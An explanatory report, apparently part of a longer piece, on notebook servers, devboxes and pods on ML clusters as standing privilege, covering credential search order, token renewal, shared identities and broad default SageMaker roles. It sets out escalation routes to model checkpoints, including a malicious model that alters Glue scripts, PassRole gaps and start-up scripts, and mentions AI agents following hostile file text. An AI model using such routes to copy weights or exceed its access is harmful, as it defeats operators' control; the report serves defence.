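# Notebook Servers and Devboxes on Machine Learning Clusters as Standing Privilege

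## What is an interactive environment on an ML cluster, and what makes it standing privilege?

An interactive environment is a session on a remote computer in which a person, or a program acting for one, enters commands that run immediately. Researchers at companies that build AI models open these sessions on the same clusters that train the models, commonly as notebook servers, devboxes or long-running pods. The sessions matter for security because they often have the same access to data and trained models as an official training run, and keep it for as long as they stay up.

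### The cluster

A training cluster is a set of servers that share a fast network, file storage and a scheduler. The servers carry graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic in machine learning. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik et al., 2024) describes two clusters at Meta, one with about 16,000 GPUs and one with about 8,000, with eight GPUs in each server. Users there submit jobs, and the scheduler assigns each job to servers with free GPUs and starts it. Meta's scheduler is Slurm, which comes from scientific supercomputing. Many cloud clusters instead use Kubernetes, which runs software in containers (programs packaged with the files they need) and groups one or more containers into a unit called a pod. Some operators combine the two. NVIDIA, for example, runs Slurm inside Kubernetes on clusters with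 more than 8,000 GPUs.

Files are stored separately from the machines that use them. On Meta's clusters, a shared file system holds home directories and Python environments, a read-only cache serves datasets, and an object store holds files too large for the file system. Training jobs write checkpoints to this storage. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights, the numbers learned in training, often with whatever else a job needs to resume. Jobs need checkpoints because a single failed task can force the whole job to restart, and failures are routine when a job uses thousands of GPUs. Kokolis and colleagues therefore keep checkpoints independent of the job that wrote them, so they remain after it ends. That durability also makes checkpoints worth stealing, because anyone who copies the final one has the model.

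### Notebook servers, devboxes and pods

A notebook server, such as the widely used Jupyter, is a web service that runs code from a browser page. The page is a document made of text cells and code cells. Running a code cell sends its code to a separate process called the kernel (not the operating system's kernel), which executes it and keeps the variables for later cells. Milligan (2018), in *Jupyter as Common Technology Platform for Interactive HPC Services*, lists a file browser and a command-line terminal among the server's standard features, and notes that the server normally runs as the user and can open arbitrary files and run arbitrary code. Anyone with access to the browser page therefore has a shell. Where many people need notebooks, JupyterHub logs them in and starts a separate server for each.

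A devbox is a remote machine or container kept for one developer, who usually reaches it by SSH (an encrypted remote login) or from a code editor. *cuda-dev*, a page in the staff handbook of a small firm called d-centralize, describes one such routine. The user starts work on a GPU machine, detaches, logs out, and later resumes at the same point, because the session runs on that machine and not on the user's laptop. The firm reboots its machines on Tuesdays when an update requires it. A reboot ends the running programs, but the machine comes back with the same files and access.

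The long-running pod is the simplest of these environments. In a quick-start guide from Run:ai, whose software allocates GPUs on Kubernetes clusters, the user requests a pod with one GPU and gives it the command "sleep infinity". The command does nothing except keep the pod running so that somebody can open a shell in it. The categories overlap, since a pod can host a notebook server and a devbox can be a pod.

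Researchers want these sessions because their work comes in short bursts. *NotebookOS* (Carver, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analysed records of notebook training on Adobe's AI platform from the summer of 2021. Half of the tasks finished within two minutes and three quarters within five. The median gap between tasks was five minutes, which *NotebookOS* attributes to people making small changes and trying again. The kernel keeps its variables in memory between tasks, so a user can change one line and rerun it without rebuilding everything that came before. Some services run notebooks through a batch scheduler, but *NotebookOS* objects that starting a container and waiting in a queue then spoil the interactivity.

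The other reason is debugging, because a mistake is much quicker to find in a live session than after a wait in the queue. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) reports that about 40% of jobs failed on two clusters used to develop language models, and that most jobs there requested a single GPU. Both sets of figures are old enough that they mainly describe people typing commands. Coding agents, which can issue commands around the clock, have probably changed the pattern of use since then.

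### Privilege, and what makes it stand

In computer security, a privilege is permission to do something on a system, such as reading a file, starting a machine or changing another account's permissions. The usual rule is *least privilege*, which NIST, the US standards institute, defines in its glossary as restricting users, "or processes acting on behalf of users", to the minimum they need for their assigned tasks. Including processes matters on a cluster, where it is nearly always a program that opens the file.

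Standing privilege is access that stays available whether or not anyone needs it at the moment. It differs from least privilege, which concerns how much an account may do. An account that can read only one folder has little privilege, but if it can read that folder at any time, the privilege is standing. The alternative is just-in-time access, which is granted on request for a stated task and lapses after a set time. Microsoft's cloud security benchmark describes the procedure for administrators. The user requests a role and gives a reason and a time window, an approver may have to agree, and the role expires automatically, typically after one to eight hours. The benchmark gives stolen credentials and insiders as the two main reasons for this procedure, and adds that people forget to remove roles when a task is over.

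Zero standing access can work in a very large organisation. Microsoft says that, by default, its staff have no standing privileged access to any Microsoft 365 environment or to customers' data there, and must request it for a narrow action and a limited time. But Microsoft 365 is built so that software does most of the operating and people seldom need to touch a server. A researcher debugging a model may need access to it all afternoon and again the next morning. Microsoft's example therefore shows that people can operate a service without standing access, but it is weaker evidence that researchers can work that way.

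### A batch job and a session compared

A batch job is a program that runs unattended after a user submits it to the scheduler. Most training runs this way. Training jobs also hold serious privileges, since they must read data and write checkpoints, so we have to compare them with interactive sessions on specific points.

An interactive environment can often reach everything that a training job can, and vendors present this as a benefit. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker HyperPod now supports running IDEs and Notebooks* (2025) announced that developers could run notebooks and code editors on the same persistent clusters they use for training, and share data with training jobs through mounted file systems. HyperPod is Amazon's managed service for such clusters. A later product text, HKU SPACE's *Run interactive IDEs on Amazon EKS with SageMaker AI*, argues that data scientists who leave the cluster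 to use a notebook lose the GPU machines, shared storage and access roles their pipelines depend on.

The pattern is older than the cloud products. *MIT SuperCloud Portal Workspace* (Prout, Arcand and colleagues, 2017) describes a web portal that starts notebooks as cluster jobs and limits users to what they could already do over SSH. This rule is sensible, but it gives the notebook all of the user's access. The paper adds that scientific clusters traditionally give users unrestricted access to the internal network. However, according to AWS's *IDEs and Notebooks*, administrators define the default file systems and computing resources for these sessions, so they could give them less than a training job gets. Sessions also get rights through credentials, not just mounted storage.

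An interactive session has no natural end, because it doesn't depend on a program finishing. A batch job ends when its program ends, and usually has a time limit as well. On Meta's clusters a job may run for at most seven days, and after two hours the scheduler may interrupt it to make room for another. A training run of several weeks is therefore a chain of jobs, and the access of the run as a whole can last as long as a devbox. Platforms also tend to protect sessions from interruption so that users don't lose work. According to NVIDIA's documentation for Run:ai, the scheduler by default does not interrupt an interactive workspace once it has its resources. AWS's *Task governance for Interactive Spaces on HyperPod* advises administrators to keep sessions off borrowed capacity, which another team could reclaim, and to let sessions displace the team's own lower-priority jobs.

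Carver and colleagues observe that many users leave notebooks idle until the provider reclaims the resources. In the Adobe records, reserved GPUs were idle over 81% of the time, and nearly 70% of GPUs did no work during the entire session that held them. These figures show that how long a session lasts is only loosely related to how much GPU work is done in it. They overstate how long sessions were unattended, however, because a GPU can also be idle while its user reads or writes code.

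Interactive sessions do not have to be long-lived, though. The University of Chicago's *Interactive Sessions (JupyterLab)* policy limits each user to one session, with a maximum of four hours and two GPUs, and directs users who need longer to the batch queue. The same page warns that a dropped SSH connection does not always release the machine, so a user who closes their laptop may unknowingly leave a session running. Some clusters add shutdown timers. For instance, Ben-Gurion University's *Workloads in the BGU HPC Cluster* describes workspaces that stop once their GPUs have been idle for a set period.

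A batch job on a Slurm cluster starts from a script that the user submits, so a colleague or an automatic check could read the script before it runs, and the operator could keep a copy. But Slurm doesn't require anyone to read it, and the script can download more code once it is running. A script can even start a notebook server, as in Milligan's service at the University of Minnesota, which launches each user's server as an ordinary batch job. The submitted script then shows that a server started, but not the commands the user typed into it afterwards.

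In a session, the researcher writes each command just before running it, usually based on the output of the last one. This is the hardest difference between a session and a submitted job to remove. An operator can limit what a session reaches and how long it lasts without making it unusable, but if a reviewer had to approve each command, the researcher would be back to submitting jobs and waiting. Controls on a session must therefore rely mostly on limits set in advance and records read later.

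### Who could misuse a session

The first person to consider is the researcher, who is authorized to use the environment. A researcher might copy a model on purpose or delete one by typing the wrong path. Microsoft designs the access rules for Microsoft 365 on the assumption that everyone, including its own staff, is a potential threat.

A thief who has the researcher's login gets the same session without having to exploit a software flaw. Stolen logins are a common method of attack. CrowdStrike, a security company, attributes 35% of cloud incidents in 2025 to the abuse of valid accounts. CrowdStrike sells protection against such abuse, and its figure covers cloud customers of all kinds, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens on research clusters.

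An outsider who can reach a notebook server may not need a cluster login. *The SDSC Satellite Reverse Proxy Service for Launching Secure Jupyter Notebooks* (Thomas, Kandes and colleagues, written in about 2021 and posted online in 2025) reports that users of the San Diego Supercomputer Center started notebooks with default settings, over unencrypted connections, and took little care of the web address. An eavesdropper could collect the address and the password together. The paper calls the notebook "a backdoor into the user's account", and reports that users asked to do extra work to secure it keep doing the easy, insecure thing.

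Malicious code can also arrive in a software package. Researchers install packages constantly, often with a single command, and the package's code runs with the rights of the session that called it. Here the researcher did type the command, but didn't know what it would do.

The last party is an AI agent, which types its own commands in the session. Staff at d-centralize run Anthropic's model Claude inside their GPU boxes, and the Chicago policy allows one session per user to prevent "agent-driven resubmission loops". Anthropic's job notice for a *Staff Software Engineer, Developer Productivity (Dev Environments)* describes development environments for the people who build Claude and, increasingly, for Claude itself. The engineer would design the boundary between local experiments and shared research and production systems. The notice is evidence that Anthropic wants such a boundary, but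 it doesn't show how well any existing one works. An agent can do harm by misreading its instructions, following hostile text in a file, or pursuing a goal that nobody gave it.

If the researcher, the thief and the package all act through the same session, the storage service receives their requests under the same identity, so a permission check on that identity cannot distinguish between them.

### An illustrative case

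In this invented example, a researcher at an AI developer keeps one devbox for 30 days. The devbox uses the same workload identity (the non-human account of a job or server) as the team's training jobs. That identity can read one bucket, a named container in cloud object storage, where the team keeps its checkpoints.

Suppose that over thirty days, or 720 hours, the researcher needs the checkpoints for two four-hour tasks. The devbox can read the bucket the whole time, but for 712 of those hours, about 99%, no task requires it. With just-in-time access in four-hour windows, the devbox could read the bucket for only eight hours. Hours are a crude measure of the danger, because an intruder needs only enough time to copy one checkpoint.

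## How does a typed command acquire the rights of a training job?

The researcher with the 30-day devbox can list the contents of the checkpoint bucket without entering a password, by running one line of Python in a notebook cell: `boto3.client("s3").list_objects_v2(Bucket="team-checkpoints")`. Boto3 is the Python library for Amazon's cloud, and S3 is Amazon's object storage. The line names the bucket but contains no key or user name. Its rights come from the environment it runs in, just as they would if the same line ran in a training job.

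### How the library finds a credential

A private bucket accepts only signed requests, so Boto3 must find a credential before it sends one. Boto3's *Credentials* guide lists eleven places that the library searches in a fixed order until it finds a credential. The first two are values written into the code. Next come environment variables (named settings that a process passes to the programs it starts), then several ways of taking on a role or using a staff login, then files in the user's home directory. The last two are a credential service for containers and the machine's metadata service.

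The metadata service is an address inside a cloud machine from which programs obtain credentials for the machine's workload identity. On AWS that identity is a role, a set of permissions that a person or program can take on. If an administrator chose a role when launching the machine, Boto3 uses it without further configuration. AWS's *Read IAM role credentials on Amazon EC2 using the SDK for Java* describes the role as available to all of the machine's applications.

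On a Kubernetes cluster, one machine may run pods for several teams, so a role for the whole machine is too coarse. Each pod therefore has a service account, a non-human account inside the cluster. AWS's *Understand how EKS Pod Identity works* describes how pods get credentials on EKS, Amazon's Kubernetes service. When a pod starts, the cluster mounts a token in it, a signed file that identifies the pod's service account, and sets environment variables that give the address of an agent on the same machine. The agent obtains temporary credentials for the role an administrator has linked to that service account, and Boto3 collects them at the tenth step of its credential search. Under another EKS method, Boto3 exchanges a mounted token for credentials itself, at the fifth step.

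Google Cloud lists a shorter search, which checks an environment variable that points to a credential file, then a file in the home directory, then the service account attached to the resource where the code runs. Google Cloud's *About Workload Identity Federation for GKE* explains the last step for GKE, Google's Kubernetes service. A program on each machine intercepts the pod's request to the metadata service, gets a cluster-issued token that identifies the pod's service account, and exchanges it for a cloud access token. Only pods that run directly on the machine's network can still reach the machine's own metadata server.

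If a researcher once saved a personal key in the home directory, Boto3 finds that key first and doesn't use the pod's role. AWS notes that credentials earlier in the search order stay in use after an administrator sets up a role for the pod, and recommends this as a safe way to migrate. But an administrator who tries to restrict a notebook with a narrow new role may change nothing while an older, broader key remains. Code can also override the default order and request any source explicitly, so a session has the combined rights of all the credentials it can reach.

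Amazon is testing a new Python library that uses container and metadata credentials only after someone installs a separate package for each, according to AWS's *Credential providers*. A notebook using it without those packages would not pick up the role automatically, although a user who can install software could add them in seconds.

### What the storage service checks

S3 checks which role signed the request and whether that role may list the bucket, so a typed command and a training script get the same answer. Google Cloud's permission system works similarly. According to *Reduce identity sameness risks in multi-tenant fleets*, it treats everything with the same identifier as the same thing. Pods share an identifier if they have the same service account, identity pool and namespace (a named division of a Kubernetes cluster, often belonging to one team).

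Administrators can attach conditions to a permission. Google's GKE documentation, for example, shows one condition that allows access only before a stated time and another that allows access only to resources with a particular tag. Such conditions can limit what an identity may do, but if the notebook and the training job use the same identity, the limits apply equally to both.

A training identity can do more than list a bucket. *How to use SageMaker AI execution roles*, AWS's guide for its managed machine learning service, includes a sample policy that grants permission to read, write and delete objects in the buckets it names. A training job uses these permissions to read old checkpoints, write new ones and sometimes delete those it no longer needs. If a notebook runs under the same policy, a user can destroy a checkpoint by mistyping a path.

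### Why expiry does not end the access

The credential that Boto3 receives from the metadata service is temporary. AWS's *Retrieve security credentials from instance metadata* says that new credentials are available at least five minutes before the old ones expire. A GKE access token lasts one hour by default, and Google's client libraries get a new one if it has less than 3 minutes and 45 seconds left. AWS says that its standard libraries also renew credentials automatically, with no extra code. Long training runs depend on this renewal, because without it a run of several weeks would have to stop for a login each time a credential expired.

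The same renewal applies to an open notebook. By Google's figures, a program that used the bucket continuously for the devbox's 30 days would go through about 770 tokens, and no person would approve any of them. Any process in the session can obtain the next token, including an installed package or a program that an intruder has started. Short-lived credentials are compatible with standing privilege because the permission behind them remains until somebody changes it or shuts down the environment.

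They are still much better than permanent keys. Temporary AWS credentials can work outside the machine that obtained them, but a stolen copy stops working when it expires. Google warns that a thief can use a service account key, a long-lived file, without any additional information. Kubernetes has moved in the same direction. According to Kubernetes' *Configure Service Accounts for Pods*, versions before 1.22 automatically created long-term credentials, while current versions give pods tokens with a limited life. (Administrators can still create a token that never expires.)

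Short token lifetimes do little to stop an intruder who stays in the session, and they may not stop one who leaves. A one-terabyte checkpoint takes about 13 minutes to copy at 10 gigabits per second, well within the life of a one-hour token.

Kubernetes renews its own tokens too. Software on each machine requests a replacement once a token has used 80% of its lifetime or is more than 24 hours old. The cluster revokes a pod's credentials 60 seconds after the deletion time set on the pod, so a pod that nobody deletes in practice keeps its access indefinitely. A cloud token the pod obtained earlier has its own expiry time.

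Users can configure Boto3 to require a one-time code before it assumes a role, and the program then waits until somebody enters the code. The guide tells users to keep this in mind for automated scripts. A training job that restarts overnight has nobody to enter a code, so its identity cannot depend on one. A notebook that uses the training job's identity therefore skips the check too, even though its user is there to enter a code.

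Google's time condition is a better model for just-in-time access because it ends the permission itself. After the deadline, a session can still renew its token, but the new token no longer gives access to the bucket.

### Slurm and shared files

In Kubernetes, a person working in a pod acts with the pod's rights, whereas a Slurm job runs with the rights of the person who submitted it. The *Job Launch Design Guide* from SchedMD, the company that develops Slurm, describes the sequence. When a user submits a job, Slurm puts the user's numeric Unix user ID and group ID in a credential. On the assigned machine, a Slurm process switches to that user ID before it starts the job's tasks.

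SchedMD's *Frequently Asked Questions* compares an interactive shell's place in a Slurm job to that of a batch script, and notes that both can use everything the job has reserved on their machine. Slurm does not give interactive work a separate identity with fewer rights.

The user ID matters most for shared files. When a process opens a file, the operating system checks the process's user and group IDs against the file's owner, group and permissions. If a training job running as the researcher wrote a checkpoint to the shared filesystem, the researcher's notebook can normally open it without finding a credential first. Milligan treats these permissions as the proper limit on a notebook server. Although they protect one user's files from another, they cannot stop a user's notebook from reading files that the same user's training jobs can read.

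For this to work, a number must refer to the same person on every machine. AWS's instructions for Slurm on HyperPod create each user with the same name and number across the cluster and put home directories on the shared filesystem. The files can also be available outside the cluster. A guide from AWS Labs shows a shared Lustre filesystem (a type common in supercomputing) mounted in a SageMaker Studio notebook environment.

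File access based on a user ID lasts even longer than access through a renewable token, because the ID doesn't expire. Removing a researcher from a Unix group often doesn't affect processes that are already running, so a notebook started last month may keep group access that a new login would lack.

Two researchers in one Kubernetes namespace may share a service account and therefore have identical rights. Slurm distinguishes researchers by user ID, but gives all of one person's jobs and sessions the same rights. An administrator can separate exploratory work from training on Kubernetes by adding a second service account. On Slurm, this would require a second Unix account for the researcher, or a dedicated account for the training runs that write protected checkpoints.

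On a Slurm cluster of cloud machines, Unix permissions can protect the shared files while the machine's role gives access to object storage. Every application on the machine can use that role, so two users who cannot read each other's files may still be able to read the same checkpoint bucket. Even the Unix separation takes some setup. According to AWS's *Mapping cluster users to IAM principals for access*, every HyperPod session starts by default under one generic account rather than the user's own.

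### Secrets, keys and network reach

Training code often needs passwords or tokens for services besides storage, such as a model repository or an experiment tracker. A researcher can put these in environment variables, and Slurm's launch command passes the session's current variables to the processes it starts. This saves the researcher from setting a secret again for each job, but other programs started from the same shell normally inherit it too.

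Home directories also hold keys. Following the HyperPod instructions creates an SSH key pair for each user on the shared filesystem, which lets the user move between machines without a password. On Google's cloud, a login command saves a credential file in the home directory. By default, tokens made from a user's own login in this file have a scope covering the whole cloud platform, so in effect only the user's own permissions limit them. When the home directory is on shared storage, these files outlive the session. Shutting down a notebook ends its access to the pod's token, but the files in the home directory are still available to the next notebook.

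A session also gets access from its position on the network. Kubernetes' *Network Policies* states that a pod accepts all inbound connections and may make any outbound connection until a policy restricts it. If an internal database or dashboard accepts any connection from inside the cluster, a notebook can therefore use it without a credential.

Network policies can close these paths, with some gaps. A policy has no effect unless the cluster's network software enforces it. In the most common implementations, policies that select pods do not work for pods on the host machine's network, where operators sometimes run training pods to use fast network hardware directly. As of Kubernetes 1.36, the standard policy system cannot set a default for every namespace, so an administrator has to cover each one or use an additional tool. Training makes strict rules harder to write, because a job spread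 over many machines needs them to exchange data constantly, as does a session for debugging that job.

### Starting a job with broader rights

A session that cannot read a checkpoint may still be able to start a job that can read it. Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* warns that anyone who may create pods in a namespace implicitly gains access to the secrets and volumes that a pod there can mount. The new pod can run under any service account in the namespace, so its creator also gains the rights of all those accounts. The guide concludes that boundaries within a namespace "should be considered weak".

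*Submit Kubernetes Resources*, from the open-source machine learning platform Kubeflow, describes the service account of every notebook pod as "highly-privileged", and users can create other cluster resources from inside the notebook. On SageMaker, notebook code can look up its own role and pass it to a training job. SageMaker then uses the role named in the job request to reach S3. If a notebook is allowed to pass a broader role than its own, its code can use the job to get the results of that role's access.

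An administrator must therefore remove access to the checkpoint bucket from a notebook's role and also limit the identities under which the notebook can start jobs. Researchers need to submit training runs, so the administrator can't forbid job submission altogether.

### Why the rights converge

None of these systems requires a notebook and a training job to have the same rights. Kubernetes can run them under different service accounts, and the cloud services can give those accounts different roles. However, several habits and defaults tend to give them the same rights anyway. The evidence for these is mostly product documentation, which shows how the software behaves but not how AI developers configure it.

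Clusters tend to assign identities by team or project rather than by kind of work. If a user doesn't choose a service account for a pod, Kubernetes assigns the namespace's default one, so a team that runs everything in one namespace and never changes the setting has a single identity for all its pods. Google also lets administrators grant access to every pod in a namespace, whatever its service account. Giving notebooks a separate account would not reduce their access in that case.

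Moving notebooks to a separate research cluster may not remove their access to checkpoints. If two GKE clusters belong to the same Google Cloud project and use the same names for a namespace and service account, Google's permission system treats their pods as one identity by default. An operator who copied the configuration to the new cluster could therefore carry over the checkpoint access. Google recommends separate projects or distinct namespace names where the operator does not trust every cluster, and conditions can restrict a permission to particular clusters.

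Debugging gives researchers a good reason to keep interactive and training environments alike. A fault in a training run may depend on a library version, a configuration file or a particular checkpoint. To reproduce it, a researcher would naturally open a shell in the job's container image (the packaged files it started from) with the same storage mounted. If the image or its startup settings contain credentials, the shell has them too.

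The code also has to run in both places. Google lists as an advantage of its credential search that a program can move between development and production without changing how it authenticates. The search can find a different identity in each place, so the same code doesn't need the same rights in both. But if the code opens a protected checkpoint that the notebook's identity cannot read, that line fails. The quickest fix is to give the notebook the missing permission, and nobody has an equally pressing reason to remove it later.

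Separate identities also mean more work for administrators. According to AWS, a HyperPod administrator's duties include creating roles for data scientists and for cluster resources and, on Kubernetes clusters, creating access entries for users. On EKS, AWS links a role to one service account in one namespace at a time. If an organisation with 20 teams split each team's identity into one for sessions and one for training, it would have 40 service accounts and 40 links instead of 20 of each, and somebody would have to keep their policies correct as projects change.

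A shared role avoids that work, but AWS notes that modifying a role changes the permissions of every identity that uses it. If a team gives its training role access to a new checkpoint bucket, every notebook with that role can read the bucket too, including any that have been open and forgotten for weeks.

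## What can the default roles of managed notebook services reach?

Cloud providers also sell notebooks as managed services, where the provider runs the server and creates or suggests the role it runs under. Customers often accept that role without reading its permissions. Amazon SageMaker is the best case to study because Amazon publishes its policies and several security companies have tested what a notebook can do with them.

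### Execution roles in SageMaker

An execution role is the AWS role that SageMaker uses when it acts for a user, for example to start a machine, read a model from S3 or write a log. Code in a notebook uses the same role.

SageMaker groups users into domains with common settings. Each user has a profile in the domain and runs notebooks in a space. AWS's *Understanding domain space permissions and execution roles* explains that a private space uses the role on its owner's profile, while a shared space, which every user in the domain can open, uses one common role. Separate profiles can also have the same role. If the administrator gives a profile no role, it gets the domain's, according to AWS's *Permissions management*. That guide recommends one profile per person, but also a single team role where several people on a project need the same permissions.

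AWS gives an example in which a team's shared space has full access to S3 buckets and each scientist's private space can only read them. The read-only role would stop a researcher from deleting a checkpoint by accident, but anyone using it could still copy one.

In the custom setup of a SageMaker domain, which is for organisations, an administrator chooses or creates the roles. In the quick setup for single users, SageMaker creates one role and uses it for the domain, the user's profile and any shared space (AWS, *Use quick setup for Amazon SageMaker AI*). When AWS redesigned the two setups, it gave individuals presets that included full-access policies and a public internet connection, and it gave organisations a step-by-step guide, noting that many administrators did not know the common pitfalls (AWS, 2023).

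### Two policies on one role

A role gets its permissions from the policies attached to it. The quick-setup role had several, and two matter most for storage. The first, AmazonSageMakerFullAccess, is a managed policy, meaning AWS writes and updates it and customers cannot edit it. The setup created the second, whose name begins with AmazonSageMaker-ExecutionPolicy, separately in each customer's account.

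AmazonSageMakerFullAccess gives only partial access to S3, despite its name. AWS says that the policy covers certain actions on buckets or objects with "SageMaker", "Sagemaker", "sagemaker" or "aws-glue" in their names. Those actions include reading, writing and deleting. The policy text also lets a role read any object that carries a particular SageMaker tag, and list the contents of every bucket.

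Suppose a notebook with only this policy uses Boto3 to list the bucket "team-checkpoints". The command prints the names of the checkpoints, unless the bucket has its own rule against it. Downloading one of them fails, because neither the bucket nor the file has a matching name. If a researcher had saved the file in a folder called "sagemaker", the download would work, and every other role in the account with the same policy could download the file too.

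The name rule gives the least protection to models trained on SageMaker. The name of SageMaker's default bucket starts with "sagemaker", and an AWS code sample sends a training job's output there. A team that follows the sample puts its finished models where any role with the managed policy can read, overwrite or delete them.

The extra policy had no such name rule. According to SentinelOne's *Understanding Threat Vectors in Using Amazon SageMaker AI*, it let a notebook list, read and write data in all of the account's S3 buckets. A quick-setup notebook could therefore download any checkpoint in "team-checkpoints".

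### How storage access affects other services

In *Shadow Roles* (2025), the cloud security company Aqua Security reported that the default roles of several AWS services had broad S3 access, including those of SageMaker, Glue (which runs data-preparation jobs) and EMR (which runs large data-processing clusters). The Glue and EMR roles carried AmazonS3FullAccess, a managed policy that allows every S3 action on every bucket. SageMaker's extra policy was nearly equivalent.

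Someone with this access could read or overwrite data. Aqua Security showed that they could also reach other services, because many services keep their scripts and configuration files in S3 buckets with predictable names. For example, anyone who can overwrite a Glue script can control what Glue does the next time it runs the script, which it does under its own role.

The researchers demonstrated this with a malicious model of the kind people share on Hugging Face. Such a model can include a Python file that SageMaker runs when it loads the model. Their file searched the account for buckets holding Glue scripts and inserted code into those scripts to steal the Glue jobs' credentials. Setting trust_remote_code to false did not prevent this, because that option controls only how Hugging Face's own library loads a model.

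A longer chain could give an intruder control of the whole account. CloudFormation, the AWS service that creates cloud resources from a template, also keeps its templates in S3. If an intruder alters a template and someone with high privileges deploys it, CloudFormation can create a new role with administrative rights. Strict rules on the checkpoint bucket may not protect the checkpoints, because an account administrator can usually change those rules. Aqua Security considers the version of this chain that begins in Glue more realistic for an insider than for an outsider.

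Open-source software can create the same problem. Ray, a widely used framework for spreading machine learning work over many machines, created an AWS role called ray-autoscaler-v1, and its source code gave that role the AmazonS3FullAccess policy. An intruder on a Ray machine could use every S3 bucket in the account. The Ray project had not replied to Aqua Security when the findings came out. A later fix to Ray's code might not narrow a role that an older version already created, so administrators need to check the role itself.

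### What AWS changed

After the disclosure, AWS limited SageMaker's default role to the S3 buckets created during setup, according to Aqua Security. AWS also narrowed the Glue and EMR roles and emailed affected customers telling them to restrict their existing roles. Amazon replied that the services were "operating as expected" and that it had resolved the issue by changing the default policies.

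The email was necessary because the change did not apply to existing roles. SentinelOne reports that older roles keep the broader permissions unless a customer edits them. A domain created in 2024 may therefore still have access to every bucket, while one created today with the same button has much less access.

In mid-2026, the European Sovereign Cloud edition of AWS's quick-setup guide still listed AmazonS3FullAccess among the new role's policies, though the page may be outdated. SentinelOne's list of the policies on a quick-setup role does not include AmazonS3FullAccess, and Aqua Security found a custom policy that was almost equivalent to it. Because the documentation and the tests disagree, the only reliable way to find out what applies in a particular account is to check the policies on its role.

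The managed policy, AmazonSageMakerFullAccess, also still allows part of the path between services. It permits writing to buckets with "aws-glue" in their names, which includes Glue's script buckets because their names start with "aws-glue-assets". Judging only by the policy's published text, a notebook with no other policy could still alter the scripts that Aqua Security's model altered.

AWS is unlikely to remove that permission from the policy. It says its services sometimes add permissions to a managed policy but do not remove them, so that updates don't break customers' work. Each addition applies at once to every role that has the policy attached. Customers who want to grant fewer permissions have to replace the policy with one of their own.

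### Domains and other people's roles

Palo Alto Networks' *Securing Amazon SageMaker* (2024) found that, under the default permissions, giving each research team its own SageMaker domain does not isolate the teams from each other. The AmazonSageMakerFullAccess policy lets its holder list the roles in an account and assign any role that SageMaker may use to a new SageMaker resource. A user in one domain can therefore create a notebook that runs under another domain's role, open it, and work with the other team's data and models.

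This weakens the name rule for S3 as well. In June 2026, AWS published AmazonSageMakerJobFullAccess, a managed policy for job roles that lets training and processing jobs read and write every bucket in the same account. If a customer attaches it to a training role, a notebook that can read only "sagemaker" buckets could reach all the others by starting a job under that role. The policy also lets jobs decrypt S3 files that customers have encrypted with their own keys, if the keys' rules permit it.

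Removing PassRole, the right to assign a role, from the notebook's policy would block both routes but still leave a gap. Grzelak, of the cloud security company Plerion, points out in *Privilege escalation with SageMaker and there's more hiding in execution roles* that AWS checks PassRole only when somebody sets a resource's role, not when somebody later changes the code that the resource will run.

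SageMaker notebook instances can have a start-up script that runs each time the instance starts. Suppose an administrator assigns a training role to a notebook, and a colleague lacks PassRole, the permission to assign that role, but can edit the notebook's start-up settings and restart it. The colleague can add a script that runs with the training role's permissions. AWS does not check PassRole because the colleague is not assigning a role.

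This route adds little for somebody with AmazonSageMakerFullAccess, because that policy already lets them assign the role directly. It matters more where an administrator has written a narrower policy that removes PassRole but still allows notebook updates. Grzelak advises treating permission to change start-up code as permission to run any code under the role. He hesitates to call the gap a vulnerability and describes it as a side effect of the platform's design. Other services that let users change code after setting a role, such as AWS Lambda, have the same weakness.

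### Shared data and secrets

SentinelOne tested what a notebook under the older default role could reach without changing roles. From a notebook in one domain, its researchers downloaded files from another domain's bucket and Terraform state files from a production bucket. Terraform is a tool for setting up cloud resources, and its state files can contain passwords and a detailed description of the system.

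A name rule like the one for S3 limits access to Secrets Manager, the AWS service for storing passwords and keys. The notebook could list every secret in the account but read only those whose names began with "AmazonSageMaker-" or that carried a SageMaker tag. In the test, AWS refused a request for a Terraform key, which met neither condition, but returned a key that belonged to another SageMaker domain. The rule separated SageMaker from the rest of the account reasonably well but did not separate SageMaker teams from each other.

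A secret can have its own access rule. For example, SageMaker Canvas, a tool for building models without code, stores its database logins as secrets with a rule that admits only the domain's role. Palo Alto Networks notes that a user could satisfy this rule by first switching to that role, so the protection depends on who can assign the role.

The managed policy also let notebooks download container images from any of the account's image repositories. SentinelOne found a database password in one of its test images. Quick-setup notebooks had internet access by default, so a user could send anything they found to a destination outside the account from the same session.

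Aqua Security, Palo Alto Networks and SentinelOne all sell products that look for excessive permissions, and they ran these tests in accounts they had prepared. The tests show what the roles allowed, but not how many AI developers keep valuable checkpoints in an account with such a role.

### The newer SageMaker notebooks

Amazon's newer service, SageMaker Unified Studio, has its own notebooks and roles. AWS's *Introducing one-click onboarding of existing datasets to Amazon SageMaker* (2025) announced a setup that lets customers start working with their existing data within minutes. According to AWS's *New one-click onboarding and notebooks with a built-in AI agent*, the user either selects a role that already has access to the data or has the service create a new role. The notebook's agent writes code from requests in ordinary language.

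If the administrator asks for a new role, Unified Studio attaches the *SageMakerStudioAdminIAMPermissiveExecutionPolicy*, according to AWS's *Set up IAM-based domains in Amazon SageMaker Unified Studio*. The policy, last edited in March 2026, allows every S3 action on every resource, including deletion. This S3 access is broader than what the SageMaker policy criticised by Aqua Security allowed.

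AWS describes it as a policy for administrators, who need wide rights to set up a service. However, the setup also creates a first project and gives it the same role, so an administrator who opens a notebook there to try the product has access to all of the account's storage. The policy does block users from taking over each other's sessions in Glue and Athena (an AWS service for querying data in S3), but those blocks don't apply to files in S3.

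If an administrator brings an existing role, the setup requires a more restrictive AWS policy, *SageMakerStudioAdminIAMDefaultExecutionPolicy*, which grants no access to data. The notebook can then reach only the data that the role could already reach. If the training jobs use the same role, that includes their checkpoints.

Amazon is also moving some access from the shared role to the individual. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker notebooks now support trusted identity propagation* (2026) describes a feature that passes each user's identity to the service they query. Two people in the same project can then see different rows of the same table, and the logs record who made each query. This improves on SageMaker Studio's default as AWS describes it, in which every user's role session is named "SageMaker". But the announcement covers queries through Athena and two other data services, whereas notebook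 code would normally read a checkpoint file directly from S3 under the shared role.

### Google and Microsoft

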